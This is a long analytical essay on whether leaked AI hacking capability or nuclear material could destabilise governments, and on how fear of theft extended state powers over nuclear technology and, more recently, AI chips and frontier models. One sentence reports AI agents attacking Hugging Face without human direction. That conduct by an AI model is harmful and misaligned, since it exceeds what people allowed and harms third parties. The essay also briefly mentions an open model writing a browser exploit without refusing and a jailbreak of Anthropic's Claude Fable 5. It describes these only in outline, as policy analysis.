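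Biological attacks can take even longer to trace. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Some officials and commentators suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. The FBI then spent years investigating an innocent American scientist, and the government eventually paid him a settlement. The FBI closed the case only in 2010, when it concluded that a US army scientist had acted alone. He had already died, and a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove his guilt.

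If a government cannot deter or identify an attacker, it can still try to close the hole before the attack. In software this becomes a race. When a company publishes a repair, or patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Users who have yet to install the patch are then exposed. Suppose they install patches at a steady rate, after 30 days on average. The share of machines still exposed after *t* days is

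e^(−*t*/30).

Attackers who need 30 days to exploit the flaw will find about 37% of machines still vulnerable. If AI cuts that time to one day, they will find 97% still vulnerable.

In November 2026 Google reported that hackers had automated this work with a system it named exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system used several AI models to compare software before and after each patch, infer the flaw, write an attack and launch it with no human involved. Some of the models ran on hardware the attackers controlled, where no AI company could cut them off. Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack run by AI from start to finish. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July without anyone directing them, so the claim is best read as covering only attacks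 that somebody intended.

Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* gives fairly direct evidence for the tool, reporting that Google found it on an exposed server with scripts for exploring a victim's network and keeping access to it. There is little evidence about who owned it. Google inferred from comments in the code that the owners spoke Russian, but named no group or state. They seem to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and a government could function without these for some time.

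Otto also reports that Google counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew about them, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. It is unclear how many of these flaws AI helped to find, and better detection could explain part of the rise. Writing exploits quickly also produces many that don't work. After the makers of PHP, a language that runs most of the world's websites, patched two serious flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them failed, and AI had probably written them.

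Open models may be getting closer to breaking into harder targets. The newsletter writer Zvi reports a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, developed an attack for about $1,000 that took control of the Firefox browser when the user opened a single webpage. The model worked from fixes that Firefox's developers had announced but not yet released to users, and it never refused the task. The attack succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, but similar tests against Chrome failed.

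Defenders can use the same tools, and Zvi says that OpenAI has set aside significant computing power to find and repair flaws in open-source software. But repairs still require people, testing and permission. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi says in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that AI has made weaknesses easy to find "while fixing them still runs at human speed".

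### Whether the damage reaches the government

In August 2016, an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, a month before the group published the tool. On 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and encrypt their files for ransom. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped it the same day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran.

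NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread using EternalBlue and stolen passwords. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their files. It disabled computers in Ukrainian ministries and banks, then escaped to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

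The American and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military. So EternalBlue passed from one state to an unknown party, and two other states did the most damage with it. This is strong evidence that leaked capabilities can be very harmful even when a patch already exists, but weaker evidence about non-state actors. Criminals also used EternalBlue, but often only to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Neither attack destabilised a state, and Ukraine's government continued to function although it was already at war with Russian-backed forces.

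A leaked military AI system might be more dangerous than EternalBlue. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) expect states to build autonomous software to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives a state leverage over its rivals. Software that escapes its owner's control can copy itself and keep attacking, whereas a drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Criminal gangs have little commercial reason to develop a weapon against infrastructure, but a leak could give them one. Dubber and Lazar want governments to keep these agents from rogue actors, though in 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one.

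The 2022 attacks on Costa Rica better show what a non-state group can do to a government. In April, Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, broke into the finance ministry's network and demanded $10 million. The government refused to pay. It had to shut down its tax and customs platforms, traders went back to paper forms, and the attack spread to more than two dozen public bodies. Conti doubled its demand and called on Costa Ricans to overthrow their government. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president, and soon afterwards said the country was at war. At the end of May another gang, Hive, attacked the social security agency, and hospitals lost access to their digital records.

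For several weeks the Costa Rican state could not properly collect taxes or process imports, so it was destabilised in a limited sense. But power changed hands on schedule during the crisis, nobody rose up, and the ministry had its main systems running again by late June. Conti had broken up by then. Someone had leaked its internal messages after it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and its members abandoned the name in May. The United States offered up to $10 million for information on the leaders, most of whom stayed out of reach.

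Conti did all this months before ChatGPT appeared. AI would therefore have to make such attacks much more frequent, or much harder to recover from, before they threatened a state more seriously than Conti did.

### The incidents of autumn 2026

Attacks seem to have become more frequent in October 2026, which security specialists named Black October. *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, in The Business Times, reports a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most saw large increases in breaches, many between 30% and 100%, compared with a year earlier or the rest of 2026. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June.

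Other firms reported a smaller rise or none. Sophos and Huntress told Reuters that their number of incidents had not changed in a year, according to UA.News' *Cybersecurity firms report surge in incidents in October 2026*, and Rapid7 had 41% more incidents but no increase in severe ones. All these firms sell protection, and they count incidents somewhat differently, so the survey is reasonable evidence of a large rise but not of its exact size.

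Even a moderate rise in cases can overwhelm the people who respond to them. In the simplest model of a queue, if a firm can complete 10 cases a week and receives 8, the average case takes 1/(10 − 8) weeks, or half a week, including waiting time. If the firm receives 9.5, the average case takes two weeks. If cases rise 30% from 8 to 10.4 a week, the firm can't keep up, and the queue grows for as long as the increase lasts. The same arithmetic applies to a government's own emergency teams.

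Experts cited by Reuters blamed freely available AI agents for the rise, but firm evidence of AI use exists for only a few incidents. The exploit_agent server is the clearest case. The evidence is more ambiguous for the largest theft, in which hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents had directly carried out the attack, but inferred from its speed that the hackers had used some AI.

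Binance published its own preliminary account on 3 November. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers posed as recruiters and tricked an employee into downloading a malicious coding test. They then used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' devices, and from there reached the system that approved payments. An AI tool therefore had a part in the theft, but it belonged to Binance, and it is unclear how much it contributed. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*, quote a security specialist who thinks North Korea could have managed such an attack before AI.

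Two days after the theft, the FBI blamed hackers linked to North Korea, according to Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*. The sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation". If the FBI is right, the thieves were agents of a rogue state and had its protection.

Several attacks affected governments more directly. CERT-EU, which protects European Union institutions' computer systems, had recorded disruptive attacks on Hungary's State Treasury and a small British power generator in the weeks before October. Wilson lists the theft of data from Denmark's population registry, thefts from the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security, and a series of attacks after which Japan declared a "cyber-security state of emergency". Hackers also broke into Ukraine's emergency apps and sent false warnings of nuclear attack. Wilson explains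 how AI could help unskilled people do such things. This makes it plausible that AI was used in these cases, but does not prove it.

On 21 October European governments chose to take some of their own websites offline because of flaws in PHP. The use of AI is well established in this case, but it was researchers who used it, to find the flaws. Other failures involved no attacker. Digi24's *De ce tot pică internetul*, a Romanian report, attributes some of the disruption to ordinary causes such as a failed software update, and says that a Microsoft outage sent British hospitals back to pen and paper. Zvi writes that the organisations affected by another run of outages in mid-November mostly denied any attack and blamed hurriedly installed patches or AI traffic that overloaded their systems. Faster attacks can thus disrupt a society indirectly, by forcing defenders to take risks with working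 systems.

Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called the events unconnected, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, saw no sign of a coordinated attack. They may well be right, but this is only partly reassuring, because a government can threaten or negotiate with one enemy but not with hundreds of unrelated groups.

No state lost control of its territory or became unable to govern in these months. The false nuclear warnings in Ukraine are the strongest example of possible destabilisation. People who have received one may ignore the next, and a state loses part of its power to govern when people ignore its emergency services.

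### Why attacks can strengthen a government

Attacks from outside often make governments more popular. The political scientist John Mueller described this in 1970 as the "rally round the flag" effect. In Gallup polls, George W. Bush's approval rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% about ten days later. Terrorists also seldom get what they want. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups and found that they had achieved only 7% of their 42 stated policy goals.

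This is a serious objection to the claim that leakage destabilises states, at least for single attacks on functioning democracies. Aum killed people near Japan's ministries, and the Japanese state dismantled the cult's leadership within months. Costa Rica also fits the objection. Chaves stayed popular and his chosen successor won the 2026 presidential election, though for many reasons besides his handling of the Conti ransomware attack.

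Governments can also lose support if voters think they have lied. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spain's government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA even as evidence pointed to jihadists, and voters removed it in an election three days after the bombings. But the government changed under the normal rules, and the Spanish state was as stable afterwards as before.

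Both effects come from conventional attacks with a clear beginning and, usually, a visible enemy. They may be a poor guide to how people would respond to a long series of anonymous attacks that stop wages, hospital appointments and card payments every few weeks. People can rally behind a government that seems to be fighting back, but they have less reason to if it cannot say who is attacking or when the attacks will end. No wealthy state has gone through this for long, so nobody knows how much a population would tolerate.

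### Retaliation against the wrong state

A non-state attack might do its worst damage by starting a conflict between states. Wright describes two ways powerful AI hackers could harm both the United States and China. A non-state actor could get hold of them and wreck communications, energy or financial systems across borders. Or one country, afraid of the other's growing power, could mistake a computer failure for the start of an attack and strike back. Wright treats these as separate dangers, but they could easily combine if a non-state actor caused the failure.

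The risk is greatest while the evidence is weak. Suppose investigators begin with even odds that a certain state is behind an attack, and then find comments in its language. They would expect such comments in 90% of that state's operations, but also in 60% of other attacks that look like this one, because private criminals speak the language too and anyone can plant a few words. The probability that the state is responsible becomes

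(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The clue has raised the probability only from 50% to 60%, but a frightened leader whose country's power grid is ruined might treat it as proof.

States have usually been cautious so far. The United States and its allies took months to name the culprits behind WannaCry and NotPetya, and responded mainly with sanctions and criminal charges. Smaller exchanges can happen much faster. According to Wilson, similar attacks appeared in Russia soon after the false nuclear warnings in Ukraine.

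Dubber and Lazar think some states, especially smaller ones without nuclear weapons, may want a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack cuts off the country's leaders. Such a system would have to decide who was responsible from the clues the attacker had left, and it would retaliate before people had time to check. A gang that could fake those clues could therefore choose whom the system attacked.

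## How fear of nuclear theft extended state powers

A government can act against a possible theft long before anyone attempts one. The United States began extending its powers over nuclear technology in 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs and no terrorist group had shown any interest in them. It first took control of nuclear material and information, and later it and other governments also began watching people who might steal them. In the 1970s several lawyers and scientists expected governments to go much further, but for the most part they have not.

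### Ownership, secrecy and vetting

In 1946 the U.S. Congress debated how much of the wartime control over atomic work to keep in peacetime. During the debates, the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had been collecting atomic secrets, which strengthened the case for strict rules. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, passed that summer, provided for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), owned all the fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it.

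The Act also created a category of secret called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, unless the AEC decided to release it. Documents normally become secret when an official reviews and stamps them, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out in a public library. The lawyer Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government does not have to show that anyone leaked or stole the information. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the system, describes the Act as a continuation of the "comprehensive, rigid controls" of the Manhattan Project.

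Before people could access restricted data, the government had to investigate their "character, associations, and loyalty", a phrase still in the U.S. Code's *Security restrictions*. "Associations" could include old friendships. In 1954 the AEC withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, partly because of his links with communists before and during the war. The Department of Energy voided that decision in 2022.

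Fear of leakage helped produce these powers, but the feared recipient was the Soviet Union. The secrecy came too late to stop the Soviets, whose spies had already obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

### The Progressive case

Thirty years later the government used the secrecy rules for restricted data to try to stop a magazine article. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic principles of the hydrogen bomb from published sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a longer-lasting injunction later that month. American courts have very rarely blocked publication in advance.

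Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, but wrongly ruling in its favor might lead to nuclear war.

The secret had been poorly kept. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs on open shelves at Los Alamos. The government reclassified them and closed the library, according to EBSCO's account of the case. It also classified a letter in which physicists had listed public sources for the information, and seven newspapers then printed the letter. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already in the public domain, according to a later ruling of the U.S. District Court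 for the Western District of Wisconsin. Warren replied in an opinion that was classified, so the defendants could not read it.

In September another newspaper published a letter from an amateur researcher that described much the same design, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* printed the article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The government had blocked the article for about six months without keeping the information secret. But no higher court ruled on whether private ideas can be born classified, and the law on restricted data is still in force.

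### The debate over a plutonium economy

By then the debate had shifted from Soviet theft of secrets to terrorist theft of nuclear material. In the early 1970s the nuclear industry planned to extract the plutonium from power reactors' spent fuel and use it as new fuel, a practice called recycling. It also planned breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. Spent fuel is so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle it, but separated plutonium needs no heavy shielding. Under these plans, companies would have shipped separated plutonium between factories and reactors all over the country.

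Early forecasts projected that in 2020 the United States would have 2,000 reactors, about 60 plants making or reprocessing plutonium fuel, and more than a million plutonium workers. Critics called this future a "plutonium economy", and some of them asked what policing it would require.

*Policing Plutonium* (Ayres, 1975), an article in a Harvard law journal, gave the most detailed account of how guarding plutonium could extend state powers. The AEC relied mainly on accounting to detect theft, and tolerated an error of 0.5% for plutonium. A plant handling 10 tonnes a year could therefore lose 50 kg within the rules, about six times the amount the IAEA considers potentially enough for a bomb. Since accounting could miss a patient thief on the staff, Ayres expected the government to investigate employees and monitor them at work. In 1974, Congress had already authorised inquiries into plutonium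 workers' character, associations and loyalty. Kerr-McGee had made workers at its Oklahoma plant take lie detector tests, in which it asked whether they had talked to reporters, joined the union, taken part in anti-nuclear activities or had an affair with a colleague. It gave menial jobs to those who refused.

Vetting staff would not stop outsiders. A report to the Atomic Energy Commission had recommended defences against an attack by 15 trained men, up to three of them insiders, and had called infiltration of suspect groups the most important form of intelligence. Ayres predicted widespread use of informers, because the courts placed almost no limits on them. He also expected widespread wiretapping. Judges had refused none of the 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972.

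If a thief succeeded, the police would have to find the plutonium. Plutonium is hard to detect from a distance, so Ayres thought they would search house by house. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1967 that a single standard could justify inspecting a whole neighbourhood for fire and health hazards, and he expected judges to extend this to plutonium. In the worst case, he foresaw curfews, martial law and military trials of civilians, as well as brutal interrogations if the thieves set a deadline of a few hours.

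Ayres thought that once recycling began, no court would risk a city to protect a suspect's privacy. He therefore wanted the AEC to publish an assessment of the effect on civil liberties before it allowed recycling. He also admitted that a determined infiltrator would take care to look innocent, so the country might give up its liberties and still fail to prevent a theft.

John Barton, a Stanford law professor, studied the same question in 1975 for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work that year. He ranked the dangers differently. In *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, Barton (1981) recalled concluding that the most serious threat was general surveillance, which would continue every day for as long as plutonium circulated, and that crisis powers mattered less. By 1981 he expected courts to allow wiretaps and probably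 area searches after a theft. He thought detention was riskier for liberty, because the police would want information quickly and would not care whether it was admissible in court. Surveillance seems the greater danger, since it requires only the fear of a theft, whereas martial law requires a theft or at least a convincing threat.

Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, chaired by the physicist Sir Brian Flowers, a supporter of nuclear power, published its *Sixth report* in 1976. In the passages on security, collected as *Concerns About the "Plutonium Economy"* (Flowers, 1976), the commission predicted an organisation that would infiltrate dangerous groups and monitor both nuclear workers and members of the public. The organisation would also need powers to search and, in an emergency, to clear whole areas. The commission reported a widespread fear of "gradual but inexorable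 infringements of personal freedom". It was less worried about the 1970s than about what might develop over the next fifty years.

Robert Jungk, an Austrian journalist, went furthest in *Der Atomstaat* (1977), translated as *The Nuclear State*. He argued that nuclear technology left no room for human error or disloyalty, so governments would have to supervise its workers, its opponents and eventually the whole population. Elected governments would make spying and emergency measures normal, without any coup. Jungk was a campaigner and paid less attention than Ayres to what particular laws allowed. His prediction was also the hardest to test, because he described a general drift towards authoritarian rule, and almost any new police power could count as part of it.

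In *The Non-State Adversary* (1977), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) summarised the American debate. Some people thought a plutonium industry would require so much policing that Congress should reject it. Others thought it would need little more than the security already in place at military sites. A middle group would accept the industry only if Americans agreed to live with a small permanent risk of theft in exchange for limits on surveillance. The OTA doubted that this bargain would survive a serious incident, and noted that security officers tend to ask for tighter measures.

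By then the forecasts had shrunk, and it was clear that the dispute had partly been about an industry that nobody was going to build. The OTA cited a new estimate that at most 20,000 people in the plutonium fuel industry would need clearances in 2000, about 13,000 of them after a full background investigation.

### What governments did

Britain acted a few months before Flowers reported. An act of Parliament in 1976 made it easier for the Atomic Energy Authority's existing constables to carry guns. It also let them guard other companies' nuclear sites, escort material in transit and pursue suspected thieves off site. Critics objected mainly that an armed force would answer to the body whose property it guarded. In May 1977, the government told Parliament that it had greatly strengthened security around plutonium over the previous two years (Hansard, 1977). It promised to consider security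 when planning new nuclear systems, partly to reduce the need for measures that might threaten civil liberties.

American regulators also strengthened armed security at nuclear plants. *Tougher security at N-plants*, a newspaper report from February 1977, described an NRC order allowing guards at power reactors to shoot to kill if necessary. But according to Barton's later account of the NRC's rules, guards were to place themselves between intruders and the protected area, and could use deadly force only to defend themselves or others. The guards worked for private companies, and the government never created the federal plutonium police that civil libertarians had feared. In March 1977 the NRC also proposed full investigations of about 4,000 reactor workers and name checks on 2,000 more. Fear of theft only partly explains these measures, because ordinary reactor fuel is not bomb material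 and the NRC was mainly worried about sabotage.

The West German case came closest to what Ayres and Jungk had described. Klaus Traube managed Interatom, the company building a breeder reactor at Kalkar. Through a lawyer he knew, he had met Hans-Joachim Klein, who took part in the kidnapping of oil ministers in Vienna in December 1975. Around New Year 1976, domestic intelligence agents broke into Traube's house and hid a microphone there without a judge's permission. Officials also passed their suspicions to his employer, which dismissed him. The microphone produced no evidence against him.

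*Der Spiegel* revealed the operation in February 1977. The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, first defended it as an emergency measure, arguing that a man with Traube's knowledge and access might have helped terrorists. Within weeks he conceded that Traube was innocent. Maihofer resigned the following year, under criticism for this and other failures, and Traube became one of Germany's best-known opponents of nuclear power. The affair is strong evidence that fear of leakage could lead a democracy to break its own rules, but it is a single case, and nobody has shown that the service routinely treated nuclear managers this way.

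The best-known American case followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. In December 2005 *U.S. News & World Report* revealed that federal teams had secretly measured radiation at more than 100 Muslim sites in the Washington area, including mosques, homes and businesses, and at sites in at least five other cities. The teams had no warrants, even when they entered private car parks or driveways. Officials said they had chosen the sites based on intelligence rather than religion, and needed no warrant in places open to the public. Critics cited a 2001 Supreme Court ruling that aiming a heat sensor at a house from the street was a search. No court ruled on the radiation programme, and no report has emerged that it found nuclear material.

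In 1981 Barton anticipated that a sensor in a truck or helicopter might lead searchers to a single house. He also thought that Americans would resist new government powers after an accident but might welcome them in response to foreign terrorists. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania had made the public distrust the government, and there was little demand for giving it more power.

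### Why the worst predictions failed

Peter Bradford (1981), in *Responses*, complained at a symposium that nearly two hours had passed without a working definition of "civil liberties". The predictions also need to distinguish security measures by how many people's freedom they affect, because an armed guard at a plutonium store affects few people's, whereas a network of informers can affect anyone's.

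The predictions of armed guards and staff vetting came true, though on a smaller scale than forecast. The public record shows no sign of the mass infiltration and wiretapping that were also predicted as ways to protect plutonium. Security services did watch opponents of nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but often for other reasons. In 1985, a former officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, revealed that it had spied on the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. MI5 justified the spying by the threat of communist subversion. No Western government has searched a whole city for stolen plutonium or declared martial law to recover it.

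Most countries also never built the plutonium economy. President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial recycling in April 1977, mainly to discourage other countries from separating plutonium after India had used some from a research reactor for its 1974 test. President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but recycling was too expensive to attract companies, and Congress stopped funding the country's main breeder project in 1983. West Germany finished the Kalkar breeder reactor but never started it. Britain separated about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium but used little of it as fuel. Nearly all of it is stored at Sellafield, in north-west England, where guards can protect it without monitoring the population, and the government decided in 2025 to dispose of it.

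Ayres and Flowers made conditional predictions, so these decisions leave much of their argument untested. Both wrote partly to persuade governments to avoid the path that would make such policing necessary. It would be unfair to treat their success, or the industry's poor economics, as evidence that they reasoned badly.

France provides a better test of Jungk's claim that nuclear technology itself forces a country towards authoritarian rule, and its experience counts against the claim. France has used recycled plutonium in its power reactors since 1987, and for many years lorries carried around ten tonnes of it a year from La Hague, on the Channel coast, to a fuel plant in the south. It has armed gendarmes at its reactors, strict secrecy about the convoys and a special command, set up in 2017, that vets people who work at nuclear sites. But it has not placed its population under surveillance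 to protect plutonium. It declared a state of emergency in November 2015 because of an attack on Paris with guns and explosives.

The French evidence is of little use for judging emergency searches, because no one is known to have stolen a bomb's worth of plutonium in France or anywhere else. Ayres may still be right about what a government would do in the hours after such a theft. The OTA counted 38 nuclear hoaxes in the United States between 1970 and 1976, but none were credible, so they are a poor guide to how officials would respond to a real bomb.

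### Whether the powers came back down

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs described a pattern in which a government takes new powers during a war or depression and gives some of them back afterward, but keeps more than it would have had without the crisis. Higgs called this a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. New agencies defend their budgets, businesses and groups that benefit resist change, court decisions become precedents, and people get used to a larger government. Barton had already noted that American government grew, with public support, in the Civil War, both world wars and the New Deal.

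Atomic secrecy fits the pattern well. Congress turned emergency wartime controls into a permanent law within a year of Japan's surrender, and the legal category of restricted data has outlasted the Cold War. Some of the pressure for more control came from outside government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) responded to a request from an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, to strengthen federal law on security at nuclear sites.

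State ownership does not fit the pattern of expanding powers, because the government gave it up. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors but reserved all "special nuclear material", the new legal term for fissile material, to the government. Congress ended that requirement in 1964 to help a commercial industry grow. Other powers also shrank. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Congress to lower the maximum penalty for certain offences to life imprisonment, although the same proposal, listed in the papers of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1969), raised the penalties for diverting nuclear material. From 1993 the Department of Energy released large amounts of nuclear information, including the existence of 204 secret tests. A few years later, Congress ordered a new review of declassified files after officials found that some contained restricted data.

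The 1970s also brought general limits on policing. Congress repealed a 1950 law on emergency detention in 1971, the attorney general restricted the FBI's domestic investigations in 1976, and a 1978 law required warrants for most wiretaps of foreign agents in the United States. Congress and the Justice Department acted because of scandals over wartime internment, spying on dissidents and Watergate, not because the nuclear threat had receded. They loosened several of these limits after 2001. Exposure of abuse therefore seems to have reduced state power more than the passing of any danger did.

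Higgs's test is hard to apply to guards and vetting because the nuclear danger has not ended. A country with plutonium still needs to guard it, so a permanent guard force is not in itself evidence of a ratchet. A power that spreads to purposes its original justification did not cover would be better evidence. Britain replaced its atomic constables with the Civil Nuclear Constabulary in 2005, and in 2023 Parliament allowed the force to work outside the nuclear industry. In Barton's example from a related field, American courts had accepted searches of air passengers because of hijackings, and in 1979 a court cited those decisions to support searches of hospital staff for stolen goods.

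### Naming a threat to survival

Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed a different explanation, securitisation, in the 1990s. Somebody with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of a country or of something else people value. If the audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures that it could not justify in ordinary politics. The theory describes how people come to treat a danger as exceptional, and can apply whether or not the danger is real. Shattuck (1981) had already made a similar argument, placing nuclear power within a "national security state" in which officials could use claims of security to reduce constitutional rights.

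Warren's injunction is a close match. He accepted the government's argument that publication might endanger the country's survival, and set aside the usual rule against stopping publication in advance. The Traube operation and the radiation monitoring fit less well, because officials acted in secret and had persuaded only one another. The West German public heard the argument a year after the break-in, and many people were not convinced.

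In the plutonium debate, Flowers and Ayres described the threat to society as strongly as any security official did, but they concluded that governments should avoid depending on plutonium so that they would not need exceptional powers to protect it. Carter's decision, though he made it for other reasons, removed most of the need for those powers in the United States. Governments could avoid plutonium fairly cheaply because power stations could run on uranium, coal or gas.

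## How governments have extended control over AI

Governments want AI, and none has tried to do without it the way the United States did without recycled plutonium. Those that fear its misuse have tried to control the chips, the models, and the people who build or use them. Some of these controls are law, some depend on companies cooperating voluntarily, and many exist only as bills. Officials give different reasons for them, and often the main one is not the fear that criminals or terrorists will get hold of AI.

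### Chips

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, can refuse licences and blacklist foreign companies. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The department justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and its surveillance of its own citizens. It was worried about a rival state that could buy hundreds of thousands of chips, not about criminals, who need only a few.

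In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, had pleaded guilty over a scheme to ship at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips abroad, some of them to China. Smugglers are non-state actors, but prosecutors were mainly concerned about the smugglers' Chinese customers.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such schemes easier to spot. The bill would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way of checking their location. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, at about 300,000 km a second, so if the reply takes *t* seconds the chip can be no further away than

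*d* = 300,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the computer that queried it. A smuggler can delay the reply, making the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. A chip in Shenzhen therefore can't pass for one in Texas unless somebody extracts its secret key and uses it to reply from another machine. The check doesn't show what anyone is doing with the chip, so it would do little against a gang that rents a server legally.

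Commercial interests have pushed against these controls. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a rule from President Biden's last days in office that limited chip exports to most of the world. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, though it did not cover open-weight models. No American rule has come closer to controlling leakage directly. A year after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security was still not enforcing the licence requirement, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

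In January 2026 the administration also opened the way for Nvidia to sell China its H200, a much better chip than Chinese customers could previously buy, with the government taking 25%. S&P Global (2026) reported that by July, BIS had not blacklisted any company since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008. Yet the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. If fear of leakage were the main influence on chip policy, the rules would probably have tightened as models grew more dangerous.

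### Voluntary review of American models

The United States had a compulsory federal rule on frontier models for a little over a year. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the results of their safety tests and the steps they took to protect model weights. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

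Trump's own order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", followed on 2 June 2026. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), it came after reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. Trump had dropped an earlier version a few weeks before, after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) attributes the delay to worries that the order might harm American competitiveness.

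President Trump's executive order on AI directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners, whom the government helps choose. Developers can legally decline, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could nevertheless become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

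Misuse by hackers was the main concern behind this order, so preventing leakage was a large part of its rationale. But the administration asked for cooperation and expressly disclaimed the stronger power. Ten days later, it used a different law to stop a company from offering a model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use, but had added safeguards against hacking requests. On 12 June Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

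According to Reddie, a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then signed a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether abroad or inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no practical way to separate foreign users from Americans at that scale, so it complied by suspending access for everyone worldwide.

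According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

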